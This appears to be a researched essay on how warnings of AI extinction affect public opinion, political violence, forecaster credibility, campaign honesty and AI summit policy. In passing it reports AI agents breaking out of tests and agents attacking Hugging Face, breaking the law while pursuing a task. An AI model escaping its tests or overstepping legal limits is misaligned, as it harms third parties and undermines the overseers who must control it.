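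The Harvard survey and the message test are compatible because they measured different things in different people. Kestin and Soares found that an hour of argument can raise the estimates of people who choose to listen. Trippenbach and colleagues found that, among people who answer surveys for an online panel, a sentence about extinction does worse than one about jobs. A campaigner could therefore talk to strangers about jobs or children and make the extinction argument to people who come to a meeting. Neither study shows whether people then act on the message.

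### After the warnings reached the headlines

Trippenbach and colleagues made too strong a claim when they wrote that extinction messages "struggle to capture attention". Less than a year later, Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew a great deal of attention. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

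Whether all this attention changed opinion is harder to say, because pollsters rarely asked the same question before and after. These are the closest comparisons:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, 17–20 September 2026 | Yes |
| Technology is the country's most important problem (Gallup) | 1%, August 2026 | 1%, September 2026 | Yes |
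| AI may destroy humanity (YouGov, then Public First) | 53% "likely", October 2025 | 37% "almost certainly" or "significant risk", September 2026 | No |
| Technology could make my own job obsolete (Gallup) | 20%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 | Yes |

The 3-point rise in the first row took the share to its highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. But if the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. It also came after a summer of news about agents breaking out of tests, and the poll can't separate the effect of that news from that of Coxon's warning.

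The 16-point fall in the third row is almost certainly due to the wording, since it is hard to believe that fear fell that much during the biggest wave of warnings so far. The later poll, which Public First carried out for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, offered degrees of risk. Blaze Media reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Including the last group brings the total to 63 percent, which would look like a 10-point rise. Nobody can tell whether a person who said "somewhat likely" in 2025 would have said "moderate" or "significant" in 2026.

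In that poll, the same share of 2024 voters on each side, 17 percent, chose the most extreme answer. They differed more over a pause, which 58 percent on the left and 44 percent on the right supported. Extinction warnings do not yet seem to have become a party cause, an advantage that Trippenbach and colleagues claimed for messages about children.

The salience figures bear most directly on the message test, but they are the least satisfactory. Gallup began its September interviews on the first of the month, a week before Coxon resigned, so many respondents had probably not heard of him. In October, 35 percent told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues for their vote, but showing a rise would require an earlier answer to the same question. The 6 percent figure from congressional staff in the spring can't be used for that comparison, because the staff were guessing about voters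 and could pick only three issues. The October polls do show that AI still ranked far below the cost of living a month after the headlines.

People's views on remedies also suggest that they are alarmed but feel no urgency. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. Very few people in the CBS News survey wanted to stop it altogether, partly because they hoped for medical discoveries and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. As with the messages, people endorse several things at once unless they are asked to choose. When Reuters/Ipsos made them choose, 73 percent preferred safe and responsible development to staying ahead of the rest of the world.

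The autumn of 2026 does not overturn the finding that extinction ranks last among messages. The polls didn't compare rival messages, and nobody spread an equally dramatic story about jobs in the same week. Unlike a sentence on a survey screen, Coxon's post also had a named person who had given up a job, colleagues who vouched for him and a conflict with two famous companies. If people respond to harms they can picture, a young man leaving his desk in fear gave them something to picture, even though the catastrophe remained abstract. That may be a reason to test messengers and stories as carefully as themes.

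The largest change in the table is about jobs. The share of workers who told Gallup they fear that technology will make them obsolete rose by 7 points in a year. Saad's article appeared only a week after Coxon resigned, so most of the interviews probably came before his warning. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other respects, and more consistently so than any age group or party. Worry about work may lead people to worry about AI in general, as Trippenbach and colleagues hope, but the same pattern would appear if gloomy people expect the worst on every question.

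Data centres may be the most concrete issue, and the message test left them out. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72 percent opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, as saying that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." But most of the 30 percent of voters who called data centres extremely important to their vote in October were probably thinking of electricity bills and noise. A campaigner who wins their support for a local ban has not necessarily persuaded them of anything about superintelligence.

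## Whether warnings of extinction should be toned down

A message that leaves most people unmoved can still strongly affect a few. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Three months later Jordyn Abrams cited the attack when she argued that apocalyptic language about AI may be encouraging political violence. Others want calmer warnings because they expect the public to stop listening if the catastrophe does not come. Some who give the warnings reply that anyone who expects a disaster should say so.

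### Whether warnings encourage violence

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that before the attack the suspect told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race, and that he had a manifesto listing AI executives to kill. She reports no conviction, so his motive is best treated as an allegation.

The man had also joined PauseAI's online chat server. Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member, says in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, an interview from the week after the attack, that the man wrote about 30 messages there. Speaking from memory, Shapira said the man had hinted he might take matters into his own hands, and other members told him clearly that the group did not do that.

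Abrams's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Warnings of extinction lead people to believe that AI will destroy humanity.
2. People who believe this are more willing to support or commit extreme acts.
3. Softer language would therefore lead to less violence.

Some evidence supports the first step. The newcomers at the Harvard event raised their estimates after an hour of argument. New Humanist cites YouGov polls in which the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023, the year of the two open letters. That was also ChatGPT's first full year, so the letters may not explain the whole rise. People can also reach such beliefs without help from the AI industry. Abrams's own example is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who spent nearly 20 years sending bombs because he thought technology would ruin humanity,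 and who was in prison long before OpenAI existed.

The second step is weaker. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost all of them live peacefully. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who study radicalisation, separate radical opinions from radical action because most people with extreme opinions never act on them, and some people who act have no strong ideology. The extremism researcher J. M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can survive or succeed only through hostile action against another group. The Islamic State, which Abrams uses as a comparison, fits that definition, since its followers had both an enemy and a doctrine that permitted killing. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has neither, unless they also decide that AI executives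 are the enemy and that attacking them would help.

Even so, a tiny risk per person can add up. In September's *Politico* poll, 17 percent of Americans, or about 45 million adults, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Suppose, to pick an arbitrary figure, that one in ten million of them turned to violence because of that belief. There would be four or five attackers, and another ten million believers would add one more. A campaigner can reasonably accept some added risk of violence if her warnings make a catastrophe less likely, but she can't claim that her warnings carry no such risk.

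There are too few cases to replace the invented figure with a real one. Besides the April attack, Abrams's main example is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to believe in using violence to stop AI. But the dead were a landlord, a border patrol agent, the parents of one member and two of the group's own members. None of them was known for building AI, so these deaths are weak evidence about the effects of fear of AI.

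Evidence on the third step comes from survey experiments by the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe, who found that mild metaphors of fighting increased support for political violence among people with aggressive temperaments. He tested the language of combat, not forecasts of disaster. His result is a reason to avoid talk of a war against AI companies, and speakers can avoid such talk without lowering their estimates of the risk of extinction.

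Abrams recommends a narrative based on "facts and not fear", but she also thinks it absolutely necessary for AI leaders to be transparent about the risks. If Evan Hubinger really puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent, his estimate is both frightening and a fact about what he believes. Her advice leaves it unclear whether he should keep it to himself. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face five days after her essay appeared, and even a sober account of the attack is alarming.

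Some of the apocalyptic talk she objects to comes from the other side of the debate. One of her examples is a series of lectures by the investor Peter Thiel, who warned of a "luddite antichrist", a figure who would presumably stop technology. Campaigners could stop warning of extinction without affecting what he says.

Other movements have faced the same problem. New Humanist notes that environmental groups have sabotaged property for decades and that Plowshares activists damaged nuclear warheads in the 1980s. The magazine called AI activism "almost monastic" by comparison, though it did not mention the April attack. Few people concluded from the environmental sabotage that climate scientists should report less warming.

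Critics also charge that some warnings are themselves calls for violence. In *Time* in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments enforcing a worldwide halt should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) described this as a call for violence based on an abstract argument, and asked whether it covered data centres in Beijing and Tel Aviv. After the April attack, Shapira's guest, the short seller Steven Balik, made the charge more crudely.

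The charge confuses state enforcement with private violence. Yudkowsky was describing what states should do to enforce an agreement, and every law ultimately relies on force. Someone can support armed enforcement of a ban on nuclear tests and still condemn a man who throws a petrol bomb at a physicist. The question about Beijing is a good objection to the policy, since a strike on another nuclear power could start the kind of war Yudkowsky considered worth risking. But it doesn't show that he encouraged private attacks. An angry reader may still miss the distinction, so people who argue for such enforcement have good reason to spell it out each time.

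### Whether false alarms cost credibility

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued against apocalyptic warnings since before ChatGPT. In November 2026, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), he noted that the scenario *AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander helped to write, gave 2027 as its most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away.

Pinker also mentioned that the scenario's authors thought later dates about as likely as not. The scenario puts the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027, and the passage he quoted sets the killing of humanity in mid-2030. The most likely year for an event can also be an unlikely one. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 a 15 percent chance and every later year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80 percent chance that the event won't happen that year. But anyone who puts a year in a title should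 expect readers to remember it rather than the full range of probabilities.

How much trust a forecaster should lose when no catastrophe happens depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a listener thinks the forecaster and a sceptic who sees no danger are equally likely to be right, and the forecast period then passes without a catastrophe.

| Forecaster's chance of catastrophe in the period | Listener's confidence in the forecaster afterwards |
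|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 95% | 5% |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.47. Ten quiet years should barely damage Hubinger's reputation, because he already gave them a chance of up to 90 percent. But a listener may have heard only "AI is going to kill us" and will judge him by the last row. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies *if* anyone builds superintelligence, so quiet years count against their claim only after somebody has built it.

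Pinker's argument also draws on a long record of earlier alarms. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the ways technology was supposed to destroy civilisation, and suggests that the demand for such predictions exceeds the supply of disasters. The essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. Once they do, the record looks more mixed:

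| Warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| Britain will run short of coal (1860s) | Output peaked in 1913 and then declined, but oil and gas replaced coal |
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s (Paul Ehrlich, 1968) | Harvests grew and famines killed far fewer |
| Chlorine gases from spray cans and refrigerators will damage the ozone layer (Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, 1974) | Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut the gases |
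| Computers will fail when the year 2000 arrives | Little went wrong after years of repairs, and people still argue over how much the repairs mattered |

GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* says that scribes smashed early printing presses for fear of losing their work, and offers this as an example of panic. But their fear was justified, since printing did destroy their trade.

The ozone case shows a problem with using the past this way. If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can look mistaken, so a list of disasters that never came mixes foolish alarms with successful ones. A record of human extinction warnings can only contain disasters that never came, because nobody would survive to record one that did. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) questioned Pinker's worry on other grounds, doubting that a small number of people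 working on AI safety could be a serious problem. That was a fair reply in 2018, but it is weaker now that warnings of extinction lead the evening news.

Pinker thinks false alarms do harm as well as waste attention. According to *enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he cited the nuclear arms race of the 1960s and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as cases where fear of hypothetical disasters endangered people. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* also mentions a survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love.

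Iraq is his best example, because officials in that case acted on fear of a weapon before anyone had found it. But inspectors were still searching when the invasion began, so the example is a better argument for checking alarming claims more carefully than for keeping quiet about them. The survey does not show that warnings made anyone selfish, because people who already distrust others may also expect the worst for the world.

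### Alexander and Pinker

On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had spent long enough calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to defend his views in a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs and that bets should be about predictions people can verify. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity. He stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doom scenarios, but said that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person.

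Pinker takes several dangers from AI seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter. He argued that careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal liability and human control would help address these dangers, and that doom scenarios do nothing to address them. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would race to release them. He observed that many of the people driving this race came from the circles that had been warning about it.

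Alexander soon replied with an open letter of his own. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on stage. He complained that Pinker had said, or passed on other people saying, that fear of AI comes from being male or that people with unconventional lifestyles can't be trusted. Pinker replied that he had never criticised Alexander personally. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because a person can repeat insults to a group without insulting any individual.

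In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal grants that many of the people who warn of extinction, some of whom he knows, are odd, but says this has no bearing on whether they are right. He objects to critics who contrast them with Jensen Huang as if Huang were a neutral judge, because Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies.

Pinker's first substantive argument was that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if intelligence is hard to define. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' scores across very different tests. He also recalled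 a 2017 joke paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person.

Alexander then listed Pinker's past doubts. In 2022, when language models failed to add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 he doubted that progress would be exponential. So the credibility argument applies to reassurance as well as to alarm. Alexander's predictions about what language models could do were better than Pinker's, though neither man has a record on extinction.

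Pinker thinks the paperclip scenario, in which an AI turns everything into paperclips, confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate, since a system can outperform people without wanting power over them. Singal replies that the scenario requires no such drive. He describes the Hugging Face attack as a low-stakes version of it, in which agents broke the law while single-mindedly pursuing a task.

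Pinker's older objection is harder to answer. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces his complaint that people who fear AI rely on long chains of dubious assumptions. If five assumptions are each 80 percent likely, given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is only 33 percent. At 30 percent each, it drops to about 0.2 percent. Whether a warning should be loud therefore depends on how strong each step is, and most short warnings leave the steps out. Breakthrough Journal similarly concludes from environmental scares that people should examine the actual route to catastrophe.

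By then Alexander and Pinker were not far apart on policy. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, teases them for agreeing that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Alexander may be closer to supporting a ban, since Robbins also portrays him as seeing a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if safety research fails. Much of their quarrel is about whether it is useful to say "extinction" in public, and whether it is decent to laugh at people who do.

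Laughing at warnings of extinction affects who speaks. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023 partly because experts found it hard to voice their worst fears. Anyone who wants the debate to be about evidence should want people to state the fears that the evidence should test.

### The case for saying what one believes

Singal introduces the claim that AI might kill everyone by admitting that "there's no non-alarmist way to say this". Some claims are alarming in any wording, so speakers who try not to alarm people usually end up leaving those claims out.

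Nate Soares made the fullest case for plain speech in a June 2025 essay, "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger". He urged people who fear AI, including those who work in policy, to say what they believe, loudly and often. In his experience, officials treat the danger as an embarrassing fringe idea if the speaker does, but become curious if the speaker treats it as an obvious and sensible concern. His evidence comes from his own meetings, which he had no way to compare with the same meetings conducted more timidly. Officials who agree to see the head of a group that warns of extinction may also already be open to the subject.

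His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had adopted this approach in its 2024 communications strategy. The institute wants the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its staff expect ordinary political bargaining to water down any law passed for milder reasons, and think governments will act strongly enough only if lawmakers understand that their own children's lives are at stake. In their view, even a popular softer message would fail, because it would lead to laws that were too weak. People who want only safety tests and legal liability do not have this reason to be blunt, since the public can support such rules out of concern about fraud or bioterrorism.

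Another reason to state the risk openly does not depend on how the public reacts. If a danger is real, the people exposed to it have an interest in knowing about it and a right to a say in what happens. An expert who conceals a 10 percent estimate of extinction risk because voters might panic or lose interest has made part of the decision for them.

Candour also limits exaggeration. Soares and Yudkowsky can honestly use a title that says everyone dies, because they believe it almost without qualification. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can't honestly use that slogan. For them, candour and restraint both support saying that humanity will probably survive but that the chance it won't is intolerable.

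### A campaigner who talks only about jobs

Suppose a campaigner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. She has read the message test, in which messages about jobs did best and messages about extinction did worst, and she decides to talk to the public only about jobs. She believes what she says about jobs.

So far the campaigner has misled nobody. Every campaign chooses its subject, and a doctor who campaigns against smoking need not mention that she worries more about antibiotic resistance. The campaigner would be lying if she did not believe that AI would put many people out of work, but she does believe it, so her evidence about jobs is worth hearing.

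The problem starts when her hidden reason changes her advice. Imagine that parliament has time for one of two bills, and that she has made these estimates:

| | Retraining and severance pay | A limit on the computing power used to train new models |
|---|---|---|
| Workers helped | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of extinction afterwards | 10% | 8% |

Judged by her own priorities, the second bill is far better. But her audience came because they were worried about work, and the first bill is five times as good for jobs. If she urges them to support the second because it "protects jobs", she misleads them even though the claim is true, because they will assume she chose the bill that does most for jobs. A useful test is whether her listeners would still follow her advice if they knew why she gave it.

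A patient with back pain might have the same complaint. Suppose his doctor thinks there is a 10 percent chance of cancer and orders a scan, but tells him only that it will help with his back. It may well help, but he would still want to know about the possible cancer, because he might postpone a holiday or call his family, and he can't make those choices without knowing the risk.

A campaigner has less freedom to choose what to emphasize when she is asked a direct question. If a reporter asks what worries her most about AI and she answers "jobs" when the true answer is extinction, she has lied. It is also dishonest to run a campaign about jobs while telling donors in private that it is really about extinction.

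Her audience could easily find out. The researchers who ran the message test published their results and their advice, so an opponent of the second bill could simply quote them. Listeners would then have reason to doubt her figures on jobs, although these were honest. They might also suspect unions that have never thought about superintelligence of using the same tactic, or decide that she can't believe in a 10 percent chance of everyone dying if she was willing to keep quiet about it. The insiders Prospect criticised for their forecasts at least avoided this problem, because everyone knew what they thought.

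She could avoid most of it by telling a meeting that she also fears much worse from AI, that she supports the computing limit mainly for that reason, and that the limit would save some jobs too. Some people would leave, and the message test suggests it would be more than a few. Those who stayed would know what they were supporting. If she says nothing, she is doing on a small scale what Jacob Coxon accused the companies' executives of doing, sounding measured in public while being frightened in private.

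## How framings shape government policy

Governments also have to decide which danger to talk about first. Their decisions are easiest to follow at the international AI summits, because each host chose a title, an agenda and a guest list. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, South Korea a smaller meeting in 2024, France an AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In *Reframing Impact*, the AI Now Institute complains that the original idea of a safety summit has become weaker with each new name. The institute had also objected to the first summit, which came closest to that idea.

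### Bletchley Park and its guest list

In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, before the first summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) mention this in their review of 81 academic papers on existential risk.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important". They welcomed other bodies' work on those subjects, but set an agenda only for frontier AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The agenda was to build a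 shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies based on it.

The guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), names 46 universities, foundations, research bodies and campaign groups, and 40 companies and industry organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of those 40 were American. The government invited the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, as well as critics of extinction warnings such as the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade unions.

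The group was smaller on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from that day's session on testing models, names only ten countries, the European Union and ten technology companies as participants. China, which had signed the declaration the day before, is not listed.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals had protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, lists the signatories. They included Britain's Trades Union Congress, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute. They objected to a "closed door event" that concentrated on speculation about remote risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. The harms they wanted on the agenda were ones people already suffered,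 such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being refused a fair loan because of a postcode. After the declaration came out, 11 organisations that were attending published a letter of their own with a similar complaint, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*

Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, said that the narrow focus was deliberate because nobody had yet done in-depth work solely on the frontier. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, disagreed in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*. He argued that well-funded organisations were already working on catastrophic risk, that attention brings power, and that a government should use its attention to help people who have little of either. He noted that technology companies had spent €113 million in a year lobbying the European Union, while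 one of the main funds for European campaigners on AI spent about €2 million.

Marsh's comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since the first figure covers a whole industry's lobbying on every subject and the second covers a single fund's spending on AI. His argument about power still applies to the unions, which represented tens of millions of workers and had no seat at the summit. A participant who defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* thought it had moved the world forward on safety, but admitted that its agreements had little detail. Marsh also saw some use in the agreements, under which companies would let governments help test models before release. He thought such tests could also support European rules on everyday uses of AI.

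### Paris

Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. The French hosts left any follow-up out of the programme, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, and hung banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had called existential risk science fiction. It also reports that the International AI Safety Report, in which about 100 scientists had summarised the evidence on AI's dangers, was the subject of a side event while executives took the main stage. Discussions of losing control of AI also took place at side events, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

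JD Vance, the American vice president and the best-known speaker, began his remarks on AI by saying he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He added that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also warned European leaders that excessive regulation could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025).

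The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's final declaration for different reasons. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* reports that the Americans objected to mentions of existential risk, of AI's effect on the environment and of a role for the United Nations. The British government wanted clearer commitments on global governance and more on national security. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague.

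Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", the phrase the unions had used about Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio said much the same, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Others were pleased with the summit. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argues that the United States and Britain missed a chance to push speculative risks further to the margins by not signing the declaration.

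The Paris summit is a useful test of the distraction hypothesis. If talk of extinction had been taking attention from present-day harms, those harms should have received more attention when the hosts played down extinction. They received a little more, since the declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI and campaigners sat on the steering committee, though organisers restricted their access to the main summit. Investors benefited much more. Von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction statement 17 months earlier, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. The American delegation had also tried to remove both existential risk and the environment, a present-day concern, from the declaration.

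The hosts probably changed the subject for reasons that had little to do with the arguments in this dispute. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released a model weeks earlier that performed nearly as well as the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. European leaders saw a chance to catch up.

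### From safety to security

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests the most capable models for the government. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not bias or freedom of speech.

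The institute gained new partners when it was renamed. The Home Office would help it run a team on criminal misuse, and it would work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and the national cybersecurity agency. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that work on bias stayed with his own department, which had a grant competition for fairer systems and a programme on the responsible use of AI.

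The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, was "deeply concerned". He said the government had earlier promised to address a range of social harms through the AI Safety Institute. A government spokesperson replied in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) that bias had never been one of the institute's priorities. The government's 2023 launch plan listed effects on society as one of four subjects for the institute's tests, which supports Birtwistle's account, though a subject can appear in a plan and get little money.

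The new list includes both present and future harms. Fraud and images of child abuse, which the institute kept, are as well documented as biased hiring, which it dropped. In the same letter, Kyle also kept the most speculative danger, that models might cause harm without anybody misusing them, and cited Bengio's report for it. The institute kept cases with a criminal, a hostile state or a rogue model to guard against, and dropped those in which the culprit may be an employer, or a government office that runs faulty software on people who claim benefits. Campaigners against bias lost their place more to the police and the armed forces than to people worried about extinction.

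The American government made similar changes in the summer of 2025. It renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its *AI Action Plan* that July, it told the agency that houses the center to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The plan also called for testing the most capable models for dangers to national security.

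### What Delhi meant by impact

According to Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, India's summit had 600,000 participants, against just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley, and for the first time people could attend without an invitation. But according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, the organisers did not let civil society in on the day of the Indian prime minister's speech, when heads of state and chief executives were there. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, pointed out that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

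Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) argues that safety had not disappeared from the discussions. Speakers had stopped talking about annihilation and talked instead about language, culture, bias, online safety and jobs, which is close to what the protesters of 2023 had asked for. But *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, in Tech Policy Press, found in a rough keyword count of the official agenda that the main sessions' titles were full of words like "growth" and "productivity", while "bias", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing. Both accounts could be accurate if speakers discussed bias mainly in the smaller rooms. A count of titles also can't show what people said in the sessions.

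Amber Sinha, who runs the campaign group European Digital Rights, thought that the AI summits in France and India were both trade fairs. In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) notes that India expected more than $200 billion of investment over the next two years and that its AI guidelines, published just before the summit, were about as light as regulation can be. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab regretted that workers' organisations had no robust representation and that the summit had avoided the hardest risks.

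The final declaration attracted far more support than Bletchley's. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a later page from an Indian public information service, gives 91. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the declaration's seven pillars, which include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and trusted systems. The declaration is not binding, and Hickok and colleagues found no mechanism for checking whether signatories keep its promises. The United States had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, so the number may be larger partly because the text required less of its signatories.

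Campaigners complained of exclusion at Bletchley, where officials talked about catastrophe, and again in Delhi, where officials talked about growth, so it is hard to blame extinction warnings for keeping them out. A simpler explanation is that every host wanted the same chief executives on stage. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027, and Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer campaigners from poorer countries will be able to afford to attend.

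### Whether fear starts a race

*Nature*'s editors argued in 2023 that describing AI as all-powerful makes governments compete for it. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch suggest how this might happen. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they argue that once people accept superintelligence as inevitable, they stop asking whether to build it and discuss only how to make it safe. People who think this way could easily start asking who will have it first.

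The best evidence that framings shape policy is a November 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. It would probably not have done so if it had seen AI as a modest improvement to existing software.

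But the competition is older than the warnings. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The claim also fails to distinguish the belief that AI is powerful from the belief that it is dangerous to whoever builds it. A model with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose that two states can each race or stop, and that winning is worth 100 points and losing is worth minus 100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each averages zero. A second version adds a 20 percent chance, whenever either state races, of a disaster that takes 1,000 points from each state, or 200 on average.

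| What a state believes | What its rival does | Result if it races | Result if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful and safe | Stops | +100 | 0 |
| AI is powerful and safe | Races | 0 | −100 |
| AI is powerful and may kill everyone | Stops | −100 | 0 |
| AI is powerful and may kill everyone | Races | −200 | −300 |

A government that sees AI as powerful but not dangerous does best to race whatever its rival does. One that also sees the danger does best to stop if its rival stops and to race if its rival races. A warning about the danger can therefore make a halt attractive to both sides, but only if each trusts the other to keep to it. If the warning convinces only one government, the other still does best to race, and so does the first.

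American statements since 2025 mostly fit the first version. In Paris, Vance dismissed the danger and spoke of a contest to win. The *AI Action Plan*, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, compares the contest with the space race and bases its argument on economic and military advantage, not survival. Bareis and colleagues suggest that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to reconcile with Vance's speech or with Andreessen's p(doom) of zero, though all three men believe in AI's power.

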